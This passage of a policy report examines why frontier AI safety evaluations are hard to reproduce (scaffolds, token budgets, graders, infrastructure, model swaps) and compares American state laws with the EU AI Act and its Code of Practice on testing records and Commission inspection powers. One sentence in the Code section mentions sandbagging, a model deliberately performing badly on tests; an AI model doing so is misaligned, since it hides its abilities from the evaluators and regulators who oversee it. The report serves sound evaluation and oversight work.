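The scaffold can affect a model's score more than all the randomness described so far, so a second team that substitutes its own scaffold isn't really repeating the test. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with a minimal scaffold and 34.9% with a more elaborate one. DeepSWE-preview, which its developers had trained with the elaborate scaffold, did slightly better with it than with the minimal one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, reports smaller but still large effects on SWE-bench Verified: up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

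Prompts now matter less on simple question sets. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is no more variation than chance would produce on so few questions. Prompts can have much larger effects in agent tests, where they also include instructions for using tools.

The machine an agent runs on affects its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares one Claude model's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different limits on memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Extra resources, up to about three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes and did not significantly change the score. Beyond that,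 the model could use methods that needed more resources, such as installing large software packages, and solved tasks it had failed before. Anthropic's staff also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, though they did not measure this.

The token budget is a harder problem, because the most repeatable choice may be the most misleading. The invented plan allows 2 million tokens per attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens and five attempts at each task. Newer models usually gained more from the extra tokens, so a test with a small budget underestimates their ability more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that models solved about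 8% of its short cyber-security tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. If the same were true of 8% of the plan's 200 tasks, the developer's score would rise by 16 tasks, from 36 to 52. That is 26% of the tasks, which is over the threshold.

AISI also estimates how long a task can be, measured in a skilled person's working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. AISI has kept the 2.5 million limit in one series of tests to compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. A fixed limit is reasonable for tracking a trend, but a claim that a model is below a danger threshold needs tests at a budget that a serious attacker might use. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*,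 raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A plan could require runs at several budgets and publication of all the results. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the developer has found only a lower limit on the model's ability.

Graders add less to the difference between two runs, since the same grader tends to repeat its mistakes. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five identical runs of a coding agent in which most of the variation in the overall score came from whether the agent completed its tasks, and less from the AI judges. Switching to another grader is riskier, and Epoch AI warns that the choice can have a sizable effect. Kelly and colleagues had a second AI model check the answers that their grader had marked wrong, and it judged only 3% of them possibly correct. Even an error rate that small can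 have a large effect when a model fails most tasks. Among the 164 failures in the 200-task test, it would add five successes and raise the score from 18% to 20.5%.

Automatic marking programs can also be faulty. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re, 2026) found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, including badly specified instructions and checks. Correcting these raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking. Such defects matter little to someone choosing the best coding agent, but they could put a model's score on the wrong side of a developer's fixed threshold.

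### When the model or the test changes

A second team may repeat a test correctly and still test a different model, because a provider can replace the model behind an unchanged name. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions in the summer of 2026. Before they began the final tests, Google retired it and started redirecting its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers, who work at Google, noticed and left the model out. An outsider who missed the change would have published Gemini 3.6 Flash's score under the name Gemini 3.5 Flash.

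Differences between checkpoints can matter even before a release. Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints of Mythos Preview in 2026. AISI used the older one in its initial evaluation, and the newer one later became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

Outside providers cause similar confusion with open models. When Epoch AI ran the same models through several companies, some returned empty or cut-off answers, and others allowed shorter outputs than they advertised. In one case an intermediary failed to pass on the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss scored the same at all three levels. A team can catch such faults by first running a few tasks with known results. Repeating a test also requires the developer to keep the model's checkpoint, and the plan should state for how long.

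Tests also change. Software that a task downloads may disappear or behave differently a year later, and benchmark owners improve their set-ups. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits of its version of SWE-bench Verified, and model scores rose significantly. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI gave the new version its own number and reran key models, so readers can at least tell the two sets of results apart.

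Tests on the live web are the hardest to repeat. Pages change between runs, and a model may find the original questions or posted solutions. Epoch AI notes that evaluators must keep updating a list of banned sites, so the rules of the test change too. Evaluators can instead let the model search only saved copies of pages, which makes the test repeatable but less like what an attacker would do.

### What would count as a successful reproduction

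Because two scores can differ for so many reasons, the developer and the second team could disagree about whether a result of 44 confirms a result of 36. The plan can settle this beforehand in one of two ways.

A testing plan can set a tolerance band, the largest difference between scores that it will accept as chance. The developer can estimate the band by running the test several times before release. If the results resemble those for Sonnet, the band would be 7 tasks either way, and any score from 29 to 43 would count as a reproduction. About one in twenty honest reruns would still fall outside it. If each team averaged four runs instead of reporting one, the band would be half as wide. It would have to be wider if the second team used different machines, since Anthropic advises scepticism about differences below 3 points between agent scores unless the set-ups match. The developer should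 have to justify the width with data, because any result would fall within a wide enough band.

The other option is to require only that both scores lead to the same decision by falling on the same side of the threshold. This is closer to what the public cares about, but it works badly on its own. If the threshold is 50 tasks, scores of 5 and 45 lead to the same decision, even though one of the tests must have gone badly wrong. And if a model's average score is 48, two faithful runs would reach opposite decisions about four times in ten.

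A plan could combine the two rules. For a reported score of 36, it might read as follows.

| Second team's score | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 29 to 43 | The result is reproduced |
| 28 or fewer, or 44 to 49 | The decision stands for now, but the teams compare their records task by task and look for the cause |
| 50 or more | The result is not reproduced, and the developer must reconsider the release |

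The second team should rerun all 200 tasks, not only the 36 that the model solved. Some of those successes were lucky, so rerunning those 36 alone would almost certainly produce a lower score and make the model look safer than it is.

The plan also needs a rule for when the teams' scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. For example, each team could run the test three more times, and the average of all eight runs would be the final score. If that average is still too close to 50 to tell which side the model is on, the developer has not shown that the model is below the threshold, and the plan should treat it as above.

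## What have American laws required, and why was the duty to keep repeatable records dropped?

Neither California nor New York requires frontier developers to keep records that would let someone else repeat their safety tests, although lawmakers in both states have voted for such a duty. California's governor vetoed the first bill in 2024. New York's governor signed the second in December 2025, but only after lawmakers had agreed to replace its contents. The duty was formally in effect for eight days in March 2026. The laws both states adopted instead require developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their test results.

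### The California bill of 2024

California's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power to train, as well as expensive modified versions. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million in damage.

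The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer to have a written safety and security protocol before it began training such a model. Section 22603(a)(3)(B) required the protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. Under section 22603(a)(3)(C), the protocol also had to identify a procedure for testing whether the model, or a modified copy of it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer had to describe how the tests allowed for later changes to the model, including further training, new tools and the removal of safeguards. A developer that ran the 200 cyber-security tasks only with its safeguards on would have struggled to meet this requirement.

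The protocol would have served as a partial testing plan. The developer had to have it in place before training and keep the dates of all revisions, so an auditor could have seen whether the testing procedure changed after the results came in. But the bill did not expressly require a threshold, so a developer could have named its tests without saying which score would stop a release.

Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. Section 22603(b)(2), the replication clause, required the developer to record the tests and results used in this assessment in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". The developer had to keep these records for as long as the model was in commercial or public use, plus five years.

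For the 200-task test, "sufficient detail" would presumably have meant most of what was in the one-page plan and its appendices. The clause did not require the developer to keep the checkpoint. It also covered only tests "used in the assessment", so if the developer had run the test five times and relied on the lowest score, it could have argued that the other four runs fell outside the clause. The developer had to make the record only "as and when reasonably possible", a phrase that a court would have had to interpret.

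### Who could have read the records

The replication clause mentioned "third parties" to set how detailed the records had to be, but it did not give any third party the right to read them.

The public would have seen the protocol and an annual audit report, both redacted to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information. The state's Attorney General could have demanded unredacted copies of both. The bill gave the Attorney General no similar right to the test records, though a lawsuit would probably have forced their disclosure.

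The auditor would have had the best access. From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and hand over whatever unredacted materials the audit required. Because the audit covered all the duties in section 22603, the auditor would have had to judge whether the test records were detailed enough for someone to replicate the tests. Auditors could have rerun some of the tasks themselves, but nothing required them to, and some might have approved the records after only skimming them.

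Under the bill, a developer faced little risk of a large fine for poor records alone. The large penalties, up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training and up to 30% for repeat violations, applied only if a violation had caused injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Otherwise the Attorney General could mainly ask a court to order compliance. Good documentation would still have helped a developer after a disaster, because a court deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care was to consider how rigorously it had tested the model and documented the risks. The court was also to compare the company's protocol with those of other developers of similarly powerful models, so a vague protocol could have counted against it.

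### The same clause in New York

New York lawmakers copied California's replication clause almost word for word into the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. The Senate passed the act by 58 votes to 1 in June 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. New York's clause, section 1421(1)(d) of the passed text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), was slightly broader than California's because it also covered tests that a developer's own protocol required.

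The provisions around it were weaker. New York required a protocol before deployment, not before training, so a developer could have tested its model first and then written a procedure to suit the results. It had to describe the testing in detail, but New York left out California's requirement that a third party be able to determine whether the developer had followed the protocol. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits, which the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, called "unworkable". The version that passed did not require them.

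Without an auditor, nobody outside the company had an express right to see the test records. The Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services could request a nearly unredacted protocol, but no such provision covered the records. A developer could have kept unusable records for years before anyone noticed. Once someone did, fines would have been easier to impose than in California. The Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation of any duty in the section, including record-keeping, and up to $30 million for later ones, without having to show that anyone had been harmed.

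### Eight days in force

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that lawmakers rewrite it. New York governors often negotiate such changes, called chapter amendments, instead of vetoing a bill. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Hochul had proposed replacing the entire text with the wording of California's newer and weaker law, SB 53. Legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in. The resulting law, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed and replaced the whole article that contained the replication clause.

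The amendments came slightly too late to stop the original act from taking effect on March 19, 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. The rewritten version passed its last vote on March 11, but PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* shows that it did not reach Hochul until March 20, and she signed it on March 27. One section took effect at once and moved the original act's start date to January 1, 2027. The repeal takes effect on the same day, so the old text will not return. The replication clause was therefore formally in force from March 19 until March 27.

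Lists of new laws differ on this period. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force (SB 6953B/AB 6453A)* gives March 19 as the date the original act took effect. The New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect* (2026) omits the act from its March list, which includes other laws that took effect on the 19th. Either way, the clause could have mattered only to a company that deployed a frontier model in those eight days, and the Attorney General had hardly any time to enforce it. As of early December 2026, no version of the RAISE Act is in force.

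### What developers must do instead

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the new text of New York's law closely follows SB 53 in many respects.

Both laws require a large frontier developer, one with annual revenue of more than $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The developer chooses the tests and the thresholds, but the framework must describe in detail how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses whether a model has reached them, and reviews the assessments before a release. The framework must also cover the use of outside evaluators and explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards.

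When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The invented developer could meet these requirements for its cyber-security test by publishing its original one-sentence announcement and a note that no outside evaluators took part.

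Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect, for example, trade secrets or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The duty to keep information covers much less than the replication clause did, because it applies only to what was removed from a published document. If the 200 transcripts were never in the transparency report, the developer has not redacted them and does not have to keep them.

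Both laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's original ban covered only knowingly false statements, but it extended to omissions. If a developer published only the lowest of five scores, the Attorney General could argue under either version that the figure was misleading, but would need evidence of the other four runs. The replication clause would have required the developer to keep at least some of that evidence, which the new laws do not require.

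New York went further than California in other ways. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would improve safety and transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that California's law gives no agency such broad power to make rules. The office might try to use this power to bring back the replication clause, but a developer could object that keeping records is neither reporting nor publication, and that lawmakers had repealed this duty.

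A developer can also bind itself to keep repeatable test records by promising to do so in its published framework, because both laws penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | RAISE Act as signed in 2025 | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Protocol before training, detailed enough for a third party to check compliance | Protocol before deployment, with a detailed testing procedure | Framework with the developer's own tests and thresholds | As in SB 53 |
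| Record | Enough detail for third parties to replicate the tests; kept for the period of use plus five years | Same level of detail and same period | Only information redacted from published documents; kept for five years | As in SB 53 |
| Publication | Redacted protocol and audit report | Redacted protocol | Framework; summary of assessments and results for each new model | As in SB 53 |
| Access | Auditor: all materials needed. Attorney General: unredacted protocol and audit report | Attorney General and homeland security division: nearly unredacted protocol | State receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use; no express right to test records | As in SB 53, but the new office may add reporting duties |
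| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, if there was harm or an imminent threat | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The reasons that officials and companies gave

Neither governor publicly gave a reason for rejecting the replication clause. Their stated objections were to the bills as a whole.

Newsom's veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes, was mostly about which models SB 1047 covered. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even when no one used it in a risky setting. He agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols, but wanted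 regulation based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. None of this is an argument against keeping test records, which could have supplied some of that evidence.

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group of academics and policy experts, and Wiener drew on its report for SB 53. The bill's July 2025 version contained a weaker form of the replication clause, which would have required developers to state in their protocols how far their risk assessments were "reproducible by external entities". A developer could have complied by admitting that its assessments were not reproducible at all, but the statements would have let readers compare companies. The committee also secured an amendment requiring annual audits from 2030. Lawmakers dropped both provisions before the bill became law.

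In her approval message, Hochul wrote that the RAISE Act would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". That complaint could apply to the replication clause, since the act did not define "sufficient detail". Lawmakers could have fixed this by listing what a record must contain, or by letting an agency do so. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes more of the message, in which Hochul mentions adding published frameworks with "standardized criteria" and 72-hour incident reports, but the quoted passages do not mention test records.

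Berman and Oberfield, two lawyers, also describe aggressive pressure from technology companies. Hochul obtained much lower penalties, but an attempt to extend the reporting deadline to 15 days failed. In their announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors presented the outcome as a victory over millions of dollars of lobbying.

The closest thing to a stated objection is a letter from a coalition of associations, which the R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, published while the RAISE Act was before the legislature. The coalition warned that developers might spend too much time on "pre-deployment compliance checklists and fixed documentation criteria" that technical progress could make obsolete, and that consumers might end up less protected. This criticism could apply to the replication clause, among other duties,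 but nothing suggests that it persuaded Hochul to remove that clause.

The clause most likely disappeared because Hochul started from California's law, which did not contain it. Legislators won back faster incident reports and gained a new oversight office, but it is unclear whether they tried to save the clause. Industry had a reason to prefer wording shared with California. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents technology companies in New York, welcomed the closer match as a step away from "patchwork policy", and a duty that existed only in New York would have been part of that patchwork.

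### Flexible disclosure or prescribed testing

Supporters of flexible disclosure say that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to prescribe how to test it. The coalition in the R Street letter argued that developers make progress through rapid testing and refinement, which rigid duties before each release would slow. The argument is partly right, because a test that used a token budget set in 2024 might seriously understate what a 2026 model can do. Developers could also train their models for a fixed public test.

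This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but the replication clause did not do that. The duty applied to whatever tests a developer was using at the time, so it would have changed with the technology. Under either bill, a developer could have replaced all its benchmarks from one model to the next, as long as it recorded what it had done. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) made a similar point about an earlier version of that bill as a whole, calling its requirements "not onerous" partly because the risk assessments broadly matched procedures that the developers already claimed to follow.

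Opponents could still object to the cost. Storage would be cheap, since the 200-task test, with three attempts per task and at most 2 million tokens per attempt, would produce no more than 1.2 billion tokens of transcripts, or roughly 5 gigabytes of text. The larger cost would be the time skilled staff spent preserving the test machines and writing instructions that a stranger could follow, often in the busy weeks before a release. That seems affordable for companies that spend over $100 million on training a single model. Detailed records also create legal risks, because a plaintiff could use them against the company. This is a more serious reason for companies to resist, but it is also one reason the records would be useful to everyone else.

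The main complaint about flexible disclosure is that it lets companies set their own standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill set no particular standards for safety plans and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risks. The committee therefore wanted independent audits, and compared relying on developers' own assessments to letting students grade their own exams. New York's law has the same weakness. Its opening findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures", but each company decides what to test and where to set its thresholds.

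The penalties may encourage vagueness. A developer that promises in its framework to run 200 specified tasks, with three attempts at each and a threshold of 25%, can break that promise in several ways and face a fine of up to $1 million. It is much harder to show a violation if the framework promises only to "conduct appropriate cyber-security evaluations". SB 1047 would have partly offset this incentive, because a court could have compared a company's protocol with those of its competitors.

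Defenders of the new laws can reply that a framework must describe the developer's practices "in detail", so the Attorney General could fine a company for publishing an empty one. They can also cite California's working group, which argued that if companies must disclose their safety practices, customers and the public will notice who falls behind, and this could start a "race to the top". But the working group expected this from disclosure combined with outside verification, and SB 53 requires only disclosure. Readers comparing two companies' summaries may draw the wrong conclusion, because the company that tests its model thoroughly may report a higher, more alarming score than the one that tests badly. Illinois has since passed an audit law, which could supply some of the missing verification.

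The patchwork argument is strongest where states make conflicting demands, such as different deadlines or definitions of an incident. It is weaker for test records, since a developer that kept one good set for New York could use it in any other state. A state that revived the replication clause could also face a federal challenge. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considered even the lighter laws in California and New York prime targets.

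## What does European law require of testing, and what may the Commission inspect?

European law comes closer than American law to requiring reproducible safety tests. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, and a voluntary Code of Practice commits its signatories to making these evaluations reproducible. Most leading Western developers have signed the Code. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to demand a developer's documents, test its models and fine it.

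### The duty to evaluate

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models advanced enough to do serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. Any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to pose this risk. Article 55, as reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires developers to evaluate such models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. These duties began on 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*.

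The act does not name any protocol, and few generally accepted ones exist for testing dangerous abilities, so the developer with the 200 cyber-security tasks could not look up the right token budget or number of attempts. Annex XI requires the developer to describe its evaluation methods and results in detail in its technical documentation, but does not require the tests to be repeatable.

A developer can rely on an approved code of practice to show that it complies. It can also follow a European harmonised standard, which creates a legal presumption of compliance. Under *Article 55*, a developer that does neither has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

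Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025. By August, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only this chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories. The Code states that adherence to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

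Developers that have not signed the Code have the same legal duties as signatories but no agreed format for showing that they have met them. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, expects developers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its chapters another way. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU. If Mätzler is right, a non-signatory like Meta would have to explain how its own testing achieves much the same as the testing the Code requires.

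### What the Code asks of a test

Appendix 3 of the chapter sets the standard for evaluations in a full risk assessment, which signatories must complete before releasing a model. The quicker checks they run during training do not have to meet this standard.

The tests must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test setting. The Code's examples of evidence of this include large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, close reading of transcripts and keeping test questions out of the training data. External validity means the results are a suitable proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. A developer might show this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. In the 200-task case, the developer would have to explain how its simulated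 networks differ from those of a small company.

The elicitation rules are more demanding. Testers must use state-of-the-art methods to bring out the model's full ability and reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. They must at least match the elicitation likely attackers could manage and the scaffolds and tools customers are likely to use. This requirement could rule out the invented plan's limit of 2 million tokens per attempt. AISI found that models kept improving up to 100 million tokens in simulated network attacks, and a well-funded attacker could afford that many.

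The Code also requires that testers be qualified and have enough time, computing power and access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Where a claim of acceptable risk depends on safeguards, testers must try to break them.

Besides their own tests, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. Signatories that find nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

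### Who should be able to reproduce it

Under the Code, an evaluation is reproducible if it gives "consistent" results when someone repeats it with the same data, code, computing methods and test conditions. This should allow "other researchers and engineers" to validate, reproduce or improve on the results. The definition matches what ACM calls reproducing and, unlike New York's replication clause, covers the results as well as the procedure. But the Code does not set a tolerance, so it is unclear whether a result of 44 solved tasks would be consistent with one of 36.

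It is also unclear whether the "other researchers and engineers" must work outside the company. Samwald and colleagues list several ways to show reproducibility, and a developer may choose among them. It could have an independent party rerun the test or securely give the AI Office enough of the data, code, documentation, test environment and elicitation methods. Either would be good evidence. But the list also includes successful peer review, and reviewers could approve the 200-task test from a description without running any of it. The list also includes using publicly available interfaces, standards and tools, so a developer that ran secret tasks through a public interface might claim to have met the requirement even though nobody else had the tasks.

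The definition does not entitle a university or a rival company to the materials. In practice, the AI Office is the outsider most likely to receive them.

### The report and the records

Signatories to the Code must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model, although the office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it receives a shorter interim report. They may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The Code requires them to publish a version only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and that version can be a summary without sensitive commercial information.

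The report must justify the decision to release the model and state the conditions under which the justification would fail. It must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with descriptions of the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and comparisons with human baselines where these exist. A developer that ran the 200 tasks five times and reported only the lowest score would therefore break its commitment. The report must also describe the resources testers received and include any available reports from outside evaluators.

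For each relevant evaluation, the developer must supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five is too few to reliably catch a faulty grader. If the grader had wrongly failed 15 of the 200 tasks, enough to hide a score above the 25% threshold, five random samples would miss all 15 about two times in three. The AI Office may ask for more random samples, and 50 would miss all 15 only about once in 90 times, but someone would still have to read them and notice the error.

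Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after the model's release. They must also keep track of the main decisions in their risk assessment, so they can show the AI Office that they followed the Code. Neither duty expressly requires them to keep every transcript, the test machines or the checkpoint for ten years, so a developer could keep a thorough description and still be unable to rerun its own test.

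The Code also does not require developers to date a testing plan before they have the results. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk in their safety frameworks, but they can finalise the framework as late as two weeks before release. A developer writing its first framework could finish the 200-task test, see a score of 18% and then choose a threshold of 25%. This would be harder with later models, because the developer must date and explain every change to the framework.

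### Is the Code too prescriptive?

When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went far beyond the AI Act. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objected that the final Code still placed a disproportionate burden on AI developers. These complaints have some basis, since Appendix 3 covers outside evaluators, testers' qualifications and a 20-day testing period, none of which Article 55 mentions. For a company that releases models every few months, four weeks of testing is a significant burden, especially if the testers have to wait for a nearly final checkpoint.

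The Code leaves most choices to the developer and does not prescribe a benchmark, a pass mark or a token budget. The 20 days are an example, and a tester without a PhD can qualify through three years of relevant work. Smaller companies may submit less detailed reports, and developers need not repeat earlier assessments that still apply. Samwald and colleagues also wanted the Code to recognise other methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. A company that finds the rules too rigid can decline to sign, as Meta did, and show compliance another way. xAI criticised other parts of the Code as harmful to innovation but accepted the safety chapter.

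The complaint about legal uncertainty is stronger. The Code repeatedly requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", and defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. A developer cannot be sure in advance which scaffold or token budget will meet that standard, and the answer may change within months. More specific rules would reduce the uncertainty but would also quickly become outdated. A developer could protect itself by recording why it chose its methods before running the test, which the Code already requires in part.

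### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's powers come from the AI Act, so they apply to both signatories and non-signatories. Article 91 lets it request the documentation the act requires and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. Such a request would probably cover the 200 tasks, the grader's code and the full transcripts, if the developer still has them.

If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel. In those cases, it does not first have to show that the documents were inadequate. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before any evaluation. It may also begin with a "structured dialogue" about the developer's internal testing and safeguards.

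The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. When the Commission demands access to a model, it must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. It can ask for access through an API, or for access to the source code, the model's weights and the hosting infrastructure. It may also inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. The access can include every level that the developer gives its own employees, as long as it is appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

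Two further provisions would help a second team get a fair result. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds and capacity. Otherwise a developer could slow the model so much that it ran out of time on longer tasks. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the company does not learn which tasks they used.

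For the 200-task test, the Code and the Commission's powers would work together roughly as follows.

| Item needed for a rerun | What a signatory's Model Report contains | How the Commission could get the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Description of the released versions | Access to the model, including its weights, under Article 92 |
| Tasks and grader | Description of the tasks and scoring | Request for copies under Article 91 |
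| Scaffold, prompts and settings | Description of the elicitation, and the released model's system prompt | Request for the exact files under Article 91 |
| Transcripts | At least five random samples | Larger random sample under the Code, or a request under Article 91 |

The Commission cannot use these powers to recover anything the developer has deleted. An evaluation of the released model might miss the cause of a discrepancy if the developer tested an earlier checkpoint and did not keep it.

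The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement or directly from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would have been difficult because many people with the right skills have worked for developers. Experts must also protect confidential information, and the developer can object to any expert it thinks does not meet the criteria.

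Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, far more than the $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can impose a fine if the developer intentionally or negligently broke the act's rules, withheld access to a model, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A developer could therefore be fined for a false account of the 200-task test even if the model never harmed anyone.

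Before it fines a developer, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years to impose a fine, but each new investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years. In urgent cases it can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement.

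The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, did not weaken the power to evaluate models: the Commission's consolidated text of Article 92 has no amendments. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the changes to 27 July 2026 and describes delays to the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office gained exclusive oversight of AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model. This could help with testing, because content filters and scaffolds are often part of the product around the model.

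### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described questions about security, outside evaluators' access to models, and how developers monitor use after release. More than 30 companies also received requests about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, after which a fine is possible.

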